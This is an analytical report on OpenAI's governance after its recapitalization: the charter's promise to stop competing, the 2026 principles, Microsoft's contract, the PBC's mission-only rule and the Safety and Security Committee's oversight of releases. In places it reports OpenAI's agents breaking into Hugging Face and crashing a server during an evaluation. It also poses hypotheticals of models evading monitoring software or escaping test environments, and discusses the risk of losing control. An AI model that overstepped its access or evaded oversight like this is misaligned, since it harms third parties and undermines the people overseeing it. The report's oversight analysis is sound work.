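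The promise to stop competing does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate, as Not For Private Gain acknowledged when it welcomed the concession. The coalition still wanted the attorneys general to use the charter's principles when judging whether OpenAI is keeping its agreements, and paragraph 4 gives them a basis for doing so. California's contract is with the Foundation, which appoints the PBC's directors, so the charter can influence the PBC indirectly if the Foundation or an attorney general insists on it.

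### The promise to stop competing, applied to a case

In 2018 OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI" first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

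Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic privately shows OpenAI's leaders results suggesting that it has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI puts its own chance at 30 percent. Anthropic's chance is above the suggested probability and higher than OpenAI's, so this part of the test is met. If OpenAI put its own chance at 70 percent, it could answer that Anthropic would not get there first.

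Both numbers are guesses about unfinished research, and OpenAI would be judging its own prospects as well as its rival's. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI believes this, it is unlikely to conclude that a rival is closer.

Anthropic would also have to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and OpenAI defined neither term. Anthropic could point to its certificate, which commits it to developing AI responsibly. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic's models, like its own, have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A standard that excluded every developer with such an incident would probably leave OpenAI no serious competitor to assist, while a very loose one might require it to help a reckless developer.

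The charter does not name anyone to make these judgments. The PBC's managers would probably see the evidence first, and its board would presumably have to approve such a large step. If the directors treated the question as a safety and security issue, they could consider only the mission. There is a good argument for treating it that way, since OpenAI listed the promise under long-term safety and gave the danger of a race as its reason. If they treated it as business strategy, they would balance the mission against the interests of stockholders, who could lose a great deal.

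The Foundation's board could replace PBC directors who refused to honor the promise. But *OpenAI Report Card* counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's, so they would largely be reviewing their own decision. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model, which might slow OpenAI down, but nothing in the published terms allows it to order the company to help a competitor.

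Even if both boards agreed, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to work out what stopping means. OpenAI might end its own attempt to build AGI but keep selling ChatGPT, or it might also lend Anthropic researchers and computing power, if Anthropic wanted the help. A large transfer of technology could count as a sale of material assets, and the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for such a sale.

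If nobody made the decision, OpenAI would go on competing. The charter sets no deadline for considering the question and gives outsiders no way to raise it. Anthropic is not a party to the California memorandum and would have trouble enforcing it. California's attorney general could demand an explanation. To prove a breach, however, he would need evidence about a rival's confidential research and would have to persuade a court that a trigger OpenAI called "typical" applied in this case.

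The promise itself is also open to a reasonable objection, because it makes most sense when one or two projects are far ahead of the rest. If several companies are close to AGI, OpenAI's withdrawal would leave the others racing. Altman had used a similar argument to justify dropping the profit caps. OpenAI could have asked the attorneys general to leave the promise out for the same reason, but it accepted the whole charter. In September 2026 the promise was still on OpenAI's website, and Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how the company regarded it.

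### Who governs AGI once it exists

The promise to stop competing applies before anyone has built AGI. Under the old structure, OpenAI had also reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern once they were built. Because Microsoft had no rights to AGI, the nonprofit could have licensed it widely, restricted it to a few uses or kept it off the market.

The recapitalization ended this reservation. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation has no right to govern AGI beyond its general powers over the PBC, which are to approve safety and security decisions and to appoint and remove directors. It can still block the release of a dangerous system. But if OpenAI built a safe AGI, the PBC's directors would decide whether to sell it to the highest bidders or offer it cheaply to everyone, and they may weigh the stockholders' return. Previously, the nonprofit would have made that choice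 with the mission first. The coalition called this a "poignant loss," though it recognized that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

Microsoft's terms changed twice within six months. Under the agreement OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were exclusive only until AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so OpenAI could not end the exclusivity on its own.

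The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced what happened next. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. On 27 April they announced an amended deal. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." OpenAI published the same terms.

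Willison cautiously took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The other terms support this reading, since the license now has a fixed end date and no exclusivity for AGI to end. Neither company now has an obvious financial reason under the contract to declare AGI early or to deny it. But the change also removes the special treatment of AGI that once allowed the nonprofit to keep it from commercial partners.

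The amendment may make it easier for OpenAI to keep its promise in the charter, because Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive. While it was exclusive, OpenAI might not have been free to share its technology with a rival that was close to AGI.

### The five principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment, OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which restated the mission and listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Democratization means resisting the concentration of power and giving the public a say in key decisions about AI. Empowerment and universal prosperity are mainly about useful products, broad freedom for users and cheap computing. Under resilience, OpenAI plans to work with governments and other companies against risks such as new pathogens and cyberattacks.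 Adaptability means changing its positions as it learns.

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None |
| Duty to humanity | "Primary fiduciary duty" | No fiduciary duty; a "responsibility" to minimize harm |
| Concentration of power | Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist it, and decide key questions democratically |
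| Rival developers | Stop competing with a qualifying project and assist it | Expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
| OpenAI's own role | Stay at the cutting edge of capabilities | Build products and "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" |
| Changes to the principles | No procedure | OpenAI will explain when, how and why they change |

The most important omission is the promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) compared the two texts and found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." Under that passage, OpenAI could pause for joint research in the Anthropic example and then resume competing, whereas the charter would require it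 to stop competing. Altman also wrote "we expect" where the charter has "we commit."

The new passage is broader in one respect, because it could lead OpenAI to slow down even while it is in the lead, a situation the charter's promise does not cover.

Legally, the five principles supplement the charter. Altman neither mentioned nor withdrew the charter, and OpenAI kept it online. The California memorandum remains in force until both parties agree in writing to end it, so paragraph 4, which names the charter as the source of the principles the PBC will use, still applies.

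In its public statements, however, OpenAI treats the five principles as current. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's text. That is nearly the role that paragraph 4 gives the charter. Using a second set of principles does not in itself break the agreement, because OpenAI never promised to use only the charter's. The two sets overlap on safety and on the concentration of power, but they would conflict if a rival met the charter's conditions and OpenAI responded with temporary collaboration. Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change," but did not explain how the new principles relate to the old.

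OpenAI's more recent statements also emphasize building and competing. In June 2026 OpenAI said that its mission "means building systems that help people do more of what they choose." On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two want AI labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Shared limits would slow every lab that accepted them without requiring OpenAI to give up its place, whereas the charter's promise applies to OpenAI alone.

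In the November statement OpenAI also wrote that, commercially, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." This gives OpenAI an argument against stepping aside based on the charter's first principle. If OpenAI withdrew and helped the leading project, it could concentrate power in that project, which the charter tells OpenAI to avoid.

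## When company directors may consider only the mission

The mission-only rule binds the PBC's directors, unlike the charter, which can only guide them. Not For Private Gain considers the rule the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. The rule's effect depends largely on which issues count as safety and security, because the directors may still weigh profit on all others.

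### The default duty to balance

Without the rule, the directors would make safety decisions as they make any other, by balancing stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit under section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law. Suppose three more months of testing would reduce a small risk of serious harm but cost the company $1 billion. The board could defend either waiting or releasing the product as a balance of those interests.

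Courts will rarely overturn such a choice, as the July 2026 ruling on public benefit corporations, *Drakes Landing*, confirmed. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, distinguish what the court required of directors from how closely judges will review their decisions. The judge mentioned a possible stricter review, in which a court would consider whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness, but did not decide whether it applies, because section 365(b) already protects informed, disinterested decisions. That section makes an exception for decisions no sensible person would approve, but according to Simmerman and colleagues, the court read the exception to cover only waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for nothing.

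The stockholders who sued conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest. They complained that the board had not searched properly for better financing, but did not challenge how it had weighed the other two interests. Latsonas wrote a month later that Delaware courts had not yet defined what the balance requires. This leaves out *Drakes Landing*, but it is still largely true in cases where a board is accused of neglecting its public benefit.

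Directors also face little risk of personal liability. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance the three interests, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not normally count as a conflict. This matters because a Delaware certificate can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

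### Who must follow the rule and what they must ignore

Paragraph 8 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum says the PBC's certificate must require its board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues related to "the OpenAI enterprise," and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The Delaware statement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, is almost identical but refers to "the PBC directors" instead of "the PBC Board." Delaware's wording makes it a little clearer that each director must set the other interests aside when voting.

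Neither version mentions the PBC's executives or staff. Engineers and managers make most of an AI company's safety decisions, and many of those never reach the board. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

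Because of this and other incidents, the coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weak evidence that anyone broke this rule. Outsiders don't know whether the PBC's directors made any of these decisions, or what they considered if they did. If the directors never heard about a problem, they didn't weigh profit against safety in handling it. The rule affects the staff's choices only indirectly, for instance if directors let revenue influence a deadline or testing budget they set.

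The ban on considering "any other interest" excludes profit and also the interests of employees, customers and communities, which directors would normally take into account. If OpenAI withdrew a flawed model and thousands of businesses lost money, the directors could weigh those losses only as part of the effect on humanity, alongside the harm the model might do to everyone else.

### Why the text cites section 141(a)

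The memorandum describes the rule as "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's corporation law, probably to address a legal difficulty. Section 365(a) requires that the board "shall" balance three interests, and it makes no exception for a certificate that provides otherwise. A provision that forbids directors to consider two of the three appears to contradict this requirement, and a certificate cannot override state law.

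Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board manages the corporation except where the law or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate that does so can determine who exercises the board's powers and duties under the corporation law, and to what extent. The duty to balance is in the same chapter of the law, so a certificate can presumably narrow it.

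The power to choose who exercises the board's authority may also explain why paragraph 8 mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the Foundation, but it can halt a release that the PBC's board would otherwise control. A stockholder could argue that committee members who use a power of the PBC's board also take on the board's duty to balance. The rule prevents this argument by covering what they do as committee members.

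Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery has described section 141(a) as a traditionally immovable object that prevails over market practice. But the section lets a certificate of incorporation make exceptions, which is a good reason to put the rule in the certificate instead of in a company policy.

A stockholder could still challenge the rule under section 361, which makes the special requirements for public benefit corporations prevail over general corporation law where the two differ. The duty to balance is one of those requirements, while section 141(a) is general law. OpenAI could answer that the two do not conflict, because section 141(a) lets a certificate modify duties found anywhere in the chapter. It could also argue that a company still balances overall if it ignores profit on one class of issues but weighs it on all the others. These answers are probably good enough, though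 *Drakes Landing* did not test them. The second gets weaker as the rule covers more issues, so a very broad definition of safety would make the rule easier to challenge.

If the rule is valid, it may remove some of the directors' usual protection. Sections 365(b) and 365(c) protect decisions about how to balance interests, but a director who lets revenue influence a safety decision has considered an interest that the certificate excludes. Doing that knowingly looks much more like bad faith than striking a poor balance does.

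### What counts as a safety and security issue

The memorandum defines the term only in part. The rule covers "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role, so if the committee orders a delay, the PBC's directors cannot weigh lost sales when deciding how to respond. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, host Rob Wiblin said that if the committee had full discretion to define safety and security, it could put almost any constraint on releases. But its members act in that role only within the authority that the nonprofit's board gave them in September 2024. The board's resolution is unpublished, and the extract in the memorandum refers to safety and security practices in "model development and deployment."

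The word "including" before the reference to the committee means that the rule can cover other issues too. The memorandum doesn't name anyone to decide which ones. The PBC's directors would probably be the first to classify an issue, and they would have a financial reason to call it commercial. If that reason influenced them, they would arguably break the rule before deciding the issue itself, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

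A narrow definition of safety and security might cover only catastrophic dangers from new models, such as help with making biological weapons, and the theft of the models. OpenAI could support this definition by noting that the memorandum deals with risks to teenagers in a separate paragraph. A broad definition has better support. Paragraph 10 refers to the safety and security of "AI and of Artificial General Intelligence," which includes today's products. Both attorneys general had also written to the board the month before about ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users. In its press release, the Delaware Department of Justice extended the rule to issues related to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology," although the formal condition omits those last three words.

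"Security" must include protecting models from thieves and hackers, but it could also mean national security. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. At that point OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security".

### The old operating agreement and the letter of May 2025

The capped-profit company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, so the company did not need to classify its decisions. The agreement described that mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity." The main sentence of the nonprofit's purpose clause does not include the word "safe."

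| | Default for a public benefit corporation | Operating agreement of the capped-profit company | Mission-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | All | All | Safety and security issues |
| Place of the mission | One of three interests to balance | Takes precedence over profit | The only permitted consideration |
| Who is bound | Directors | The company; OpenAI's website described every investor and employee as subject to the agreement | PBC directors |
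| The 2018 charter | No role | Its principles also take precedence over profit | Not mentioned |
| Where the duty is written | Statute | Contract, mostly unpublished | The PBC's certificate, which is public |

On safety, the new mission-only rule is stricter than the old operating agreement. Suppose two safety plans were equally good for humanity and one cost $500 million less. The old agreement would have let directors choose the cheaper plan to save investors money, since the mission would lose nothing. Under the new rule, directors cannot consider stockholders' savings, even to break a tie.

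But the old duty also governed decisions such as what OpenAI charges for a model and which countries can use it. The PBC's directors now balance the mission against the stockholders' return in these decisions, unless a decision raises a safety or security issue. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's letters, called it "a problem" that the mission does not control everything else.

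On 12 May 2025, before the attorneys general settled their terms, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) warned both officials in writing that nonprofit control alone would not preserve the old duty. The coalition called a public benefit corporation's obligation to its stated benefit "toothless in practice," because no stockholder had enforced such an obligation in any reported case.

The letter asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to make two changes. The first was to write into the PBC's certificate that officers and directors owe their primary duty to the mission and the charter, in terms at least as strong as the operating agreement's. The second was to either give the nonprofit powers at least equal to its old ones, including the power to fire executives, or set up another independent way to enforce the duty. To show that the first change was possible, the coalition cited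 a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate define and limit directors' powers.

OpenAI's certificate meets the first request only in part. It includes a duty to the mission, which on safety is stronger than the coalition asked for because directors must ignore profit rather than rank it second. But the rule doesn't bind officers or include the charter, and it covers only safety and security decisions. When the coalition assessed in November 2025 whether profit was now subordinate to the mission, it concluded, "Yes for safety and security decisions; otherwise no." On the second request, the Foundation can remove the PBC's directors and its committee has a say over safety, but the published terms don't give the Foundation the power to fire executives.

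The letter's objection therefore still applies to most of OpenAI's business, but the attorneys general largely answered it on safety. If the Foundation replaced directors who had put profit first on a safety issue, their successors would now have a legal duty to disregard profit on that issue.

### Three decisions under the rule

Suppose OpenAI's testers discover that a finished model sometimes evades the software that monitors it. They want three more months to fix this, and the finance department expects the delay to cost $2 billion in revenue. If the question reaches the PBC's board, the mission-only rule clearly applies. The directors may consider how much harm the fault could cause and whether three months is enough to fix it. They may also weigh the benefit to patients of getting the model sooner, or the risk that a rival might release something more dangerous in the meantime. They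 must ignore the $2 billion and any effect on the share price, though they could still vote to release the model without the delay.

The rule also changes what the board should record. Greco and Guarnera advise public benefit corporations to show in their minutes that directors considered each of the three interests. For this decision, OpenAI's minutes would need to show that directors considered only the mission. A page about lost revenue in the board's papers would be routine at another company, but here it could become evidence of a breach.

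Suppose a state legislature is debating a bill that would require outside testing of every major AI model before release, and OpenAI's managers ask the PBC's board for $30 million to campaign against it. If the bill were about corporate taxes, the rule clearly would not apply. A safety bill is harder to classify. It would change how OpenAI tests its models, so the campaign is arguably a safety issue related to the enterprise, but lobbying is neither developing nor deploying a model, and the published terms do not mention it. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, and OpenAI would probably treat lobbying as outside the rule.

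If OpenAI is right that the rule does not apply, its directors can oppose the bill simply because testing is expensive, and section 365(b) would almost certainly protect them. If the rule does apply, they need a reason based on the mission, for example that the tests would be useless or that the law would favor less careful developers. A company can usually come up with such a reason, but the directors would have to believe it. Oddly, the narrower reading would make directors ignore profit when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but let them pursue it when trying to change the legal standard for safety.

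For the last decision, suppose the team that works on controlling future models has 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing, and managers want to cut this to 5 percent so that ChatGPT can serve more paying customers. Critics have already accused OpenAI of giving such a team too few resources. If "safety and security issue" covers only decisions about particular models, the cut is an ordinary allocation of resources. But a broader reading that includes the cut is more sensible, because the team may develop the tests and safeguards that OpenAI will need for later models.

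Even then, the rule might not apply to the cut, because managers could make it without asking the board. If the directors did vote, it would probably be on a whole budget, in which computing power used for safety research is unavailable to customers. They can't easily ignore revenue for one item and weigh it for the next. They could instead decide the safety team's share first, considering only the mission, and then balance all three interests when dividing the rest. The memorandum does not require this, but without a separation of this kind, revenue would influence the safety budget.

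### Revenue as a means to the mission

A director who wanted to count the $2 billion in the first example could argue that OpenAI needs money to pursue its mission. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law review essay Jones wrote before the deal, supports the general point. Jones argues that charities and public benefit corporations have to buy most of what they need at market prices, so profit is "a necessity, not a reason for suspicion." OpenAI likewise presents its structure as advancing the mission and commercial success together. Revenue can pay for safety research, and it helps OpenAI stay at the forefront of AI, as its charter requires.

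Without some limit, this argument would make the rule meaningless, since a director can describe almost any income as money for the mission. The Foundation's 26 percent stake makes that easier, since about 26 cents of each dollar the company gains in value would belong to a charity with the same mission. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the stake would help the nonprofit support programs that spread the benefits of AI. But the rule excludes the financial interests of stockholders, and the published text contains no exception for the Foundation.

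*Drakes Landing* suggests a way to limit the argument. As Greco and Guarnera report, the court repeated the established rule that directors of an ordinary company consider groups other than stockholders "only instrumentally." They may, for example, treat employees well because it makes the company more valuable, but not at the stockholders' ultimate expense. Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI's directors could likewise consider the company's finances where these affect the mission, but could not treat the stockholders' gain as a reason in itself. A fair test is whether a director would vote the same way if the stockholders received none of the money.

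Under this test, the directors could not consider the $2 billion loss if OpenAI could afford the delay and continue its research. They might be able to consider it if the delay would bankrupt the company and leave its technology to a less careful developer, because the loss would then affect how safely AGI is developed. They would have to explain why they expected that outcome and why OpenAI could not avoid it by borrowing or cutting other spending.

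A stricter reading is that "any other interest" includes the PBC's own interest in making money. The Delaware Department of Justice did want to keep "the pecuniary interests of the PBC" from diluting the safety mission. On this reading, directors could not consider revenue even if the company's survival depended on it. That seems too strict, because directors can hardly judge what is best for humanity without considering whether OpenAI will still exist to carry out its plans.

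The looser reading is weak in practice because it depends on directors being honest about their reasons. Not For Private Gain described the old structure as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose. Jones doubted that such an arrangement would last, comparing OpenAI to someone who has found a cure for a fatal disease but holds it back until sure that it isn't a fatal virus, even though an earlier release might bring "untold riches." Jones expected investors' interests to prevail once capital became scarce, which is also when a director could most plausibly argue that the mission depends on revenue. A court would struggle to establish that the director did not believe this.

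## What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release without proving why any director voted for it, which a court may never learn. The committee gives the Foundation a direct say over OpenAI's models, which the Foundation otherwise influences mainly by choosing the PBC's directors. The published terms clearly let the committee block a product launch. They are much vaguer about training and about models used only inside the company, where OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026 began.

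### Where the committee's authority comes from

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. It belonged to the nonprofit's board, which set out the committee's powers on 15 September 2024 in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that all directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases.

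The consent is unpublished, but paragraph 9 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum quotes one power it grants, "overseeing and reviewing" the safety and security practices of the nonprofit and its controlled affiliates in developing and deploying models. The word "including" comes before the quotation, so the consent presumably grants other powers.

In 2024 the nonprofit managed the whole business, so its board could give the committee part of its authority by resolution. The PBC now has its own board, so a resolution by the Foundation's directors cannot by itself stop the PBC from releasing a product. Paragraph 9 therefore also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This contract is also unpublished. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had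 revealed nothing about the right, including whether it was still in place.

The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization," and outsiders know little about that practice. The PBC may need the committee's approval before each major release, or its managers may be able to proceed unless the committee objects. OpenAI's written safety policy from April 2025 fits the second, weaker arrangement, because the chief executive decides and the committee "can review" the decision. But Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in 2026 about requests for data before a "final review" of a model, which suggests that releases normally wait for the committee. The testimony is better evidence of practice than the policy, but only the contract would show whether managers who usually wait for approval are required to.

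Paragraph 11 of the memorandum is public and much firmer. The committee "has and will continue to have the authority to require mitigation measures," up to halting the release of a model, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release." The word "require" means the committee can do more than advise. For example, it could insist on further tests or limit a model to a small group of users.

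The wording on thresholds matters because OpenAI's managers set the thresholds and can change them. Without paragraph 11, managers could answer any committee objection by showing that the model had met the company's own standard.

The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. The attorney general has no veto over such changes, and the memorandum sets no minimum notice period for them, whereas a change to the PBC's mission requires 21 days' notice. Abolishing the committee's power to halt a release would contradict the promise that the committee "will continue" to have it. But after giving notice, the Foundation's board could perhaps make the power harder to use, for instance by requiring a unanimous vote.

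### One model release, step by step

OpenAI's managers follow its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

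Each kind of ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI then needs safeguards while developing the model, even if it never plans to sell the model.

If OpenAI wanted to launch a model in six weeks that was unusually good at biology, staff would first run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests, to find out what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. For the High threshold in biology, they would assess whether the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training create a known biological threat. They would put the results in a Capabilities Report.

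The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs further study, such as testing by experts or a laboratory study by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report on the ways the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Its proposals should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible."

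This group is not independent of management. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster." The chief executive or designee also makes the final decision on the release, including how much remaining risk to accept. In the example, the group finds that the biology model falls just short of High, and Altman approves the launch.

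The framework entitles the committee to "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions, demand reports and ask for almost anything else. But managers do not have to send it every Capabilities Report, so it may not know what to ask for, and no deadline ensures that it has time to read a report before a launch.

Suppose the committee does get the report and notices that the biology experts had only a few days with the model. It could accept Altman's decision or ask for more data, which might itself delay the launch. It could also require a laboratory study, restrict the model's most advanced biology answers to vetted researchers, or halt the release. Under paragraph 11, it would not have to show that the model had crossed a threshold, so doubts about the quality of the tests would be enough.

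The committee could also act on dangers that the framework leaves out. In April 2025 OpenAI moved the risk of models manipulating people from the framework to its other policies, because that risk did not fit the definition of severe harm. If a new version of ChatGPT seemed likely to worsen users' delusions, the committee could hold it back even if it passed every test in the framework.

Under OpenAI's framework, the board may reverse managers' decisions "where necessary," but paragraph 11 of the memorandum gives the committee itself the power to require changes. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security. The memorandum should prevail, since it is a contract with the state and the framework is an earlier company policy.

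The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation, so an order from the committee binds the PBC mainly through the unpublished contract. Under the mission-only rule, lost sales are not a valid reason for the PBC's directors to resist the order. If the directors released the biology model anyway, the Foundation could enforce the contract or replace them.

The committee's role matters more because OpenAI has limited legal reasons to follow the *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This is the framework that counts under California's law on frontier AI, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that the state can penalize OpenAI for breaking it. The coalition considers it a "watered-down version" because it omits, among other things, the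 commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI maintains that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The committee and the Foundation's board are the main bodies that can hold managers to those practices.

### Training and internal use

Under the texts, the committee's power is clearest when OpenAI releases a model to the public. For most of the time before and after release, the committee has only general oversight.

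| Stage | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Training | At Critical, development must stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; no approval by the committee | Oversight of "model development"; no express power to stop training |
| Testing | The staff advisory group reviews the results | Oversight of processes and practices; nothing on individual tests |
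| Use inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents; at High in cybersecurity, large-scale use needs safeguards against a model acting on its own | No separate mention |
| Public release | The chief executive decides; the board may reverse the decision | The committee may require safeguards or halt the release |
| After release | Staff review safeguards that appear not to work | Oversight of "deployment"; no express power to withdraw a model |

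"Release" ordinarily means giving access to people outside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguished between research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. Only external deployment is clearly a release. OpenAI could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before the committee's best-documented power applied.

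The committee has the better argument that its authority covers stopping a training run, although it would have to rely on a contract that the public has never seen. Paragraph 9 puts "model development" within the committee's oversight, and the approval right extends to the PBC's actions on safety and security "as described above." Stopping a training run because the model keeps escaping its test environment is plainly an action on safety. The PBC could argue that the memorandum deliberately stops at halting a release, since the phrase "up to and including halting the release" makes that the most severe measure and canceling a training run could cost far more.

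One committee member, Christiano (2026), wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI systems capable of doing AI research could improve very quickly, and that people might permanently lose control of the result. Christiano put the risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these figures are subjective. A lab could automate its research without releasing anything, so the danger that worries Christiano most could develop before the committee's clearest power applies.

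Even with a broad approval right, part-time directors could not approve every training run, because OpenAI starts and stops them all the time. They could sensibly approve the rules instead, such as how to isolate a model during testing and who may restart an evaluation after an escape, and make individual decisions only for models at or near Critical. The published terms neither require this nor rule it out.

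### Whether OpenAI has updated the framework

OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and a July attack by OpenAI's own agents as evidence of growing risk. It set out plans to secure the company's research systems and monitor models' written reasoning more widely. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, while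 it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring would add about 20 percent in computing overhead.

Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework was still in force in September. OpenAI has since released Astra. The April 2025 framework is the latest known version, and it is unconfirmed whether the promised new one has appeared.

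OpenAI therefore missed its own target of updating the framework before a model reached Critical. It is less certain whether OpenAI also broke the rule on halting development. The rule applies until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, but does not require them to appear in a new version of the framework. In August OpenAI paused many workloads involving Astra but let others continue if they met its strictest security requirements. It could reasonably argue that those requirements were the specified safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising them "at the moment of need," when a framework is meant to settle such standards in advance.

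The coalition credited the company with the pause and did not report that the committee played any part. Under the framework, the staff advisory group reviews changes to it, and the chief executive or the designated person decides on them. Managers could therefore write the new Critical standard without the committee's approval, unless the unpublished contract requires it. The committee could still refuse to release a model that met the new standard.

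### The chair and the other members

Under paragraph 10 of the memorandum, the committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the PBC's. Kolter has held the post since before the recapitalization. Kolter may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive and any other information they get about AI safety and security.

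Kolter can't vote as an observer, but observing is valuable because a board often discusses a product long before anyone asks for safety approval. If the PBC's directors approve a revenue forecast in December that assumes a March launch, Kolter can start asking about the tests then. But his right to information depends on what the PBC's board receives. If managers don't tell the directors about a failed test, they don't have to tell Kolter either, unless the committee asks.

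The memorandum imposes this separation only on the chair. Until Christiano joined in September 2026, every other member of the committee sat on both boards. The published terms do not specify the committee's size or voting rules, so it is unclear who would win if Kolter and Christiano wanted to stop a release and the other members disagreed.

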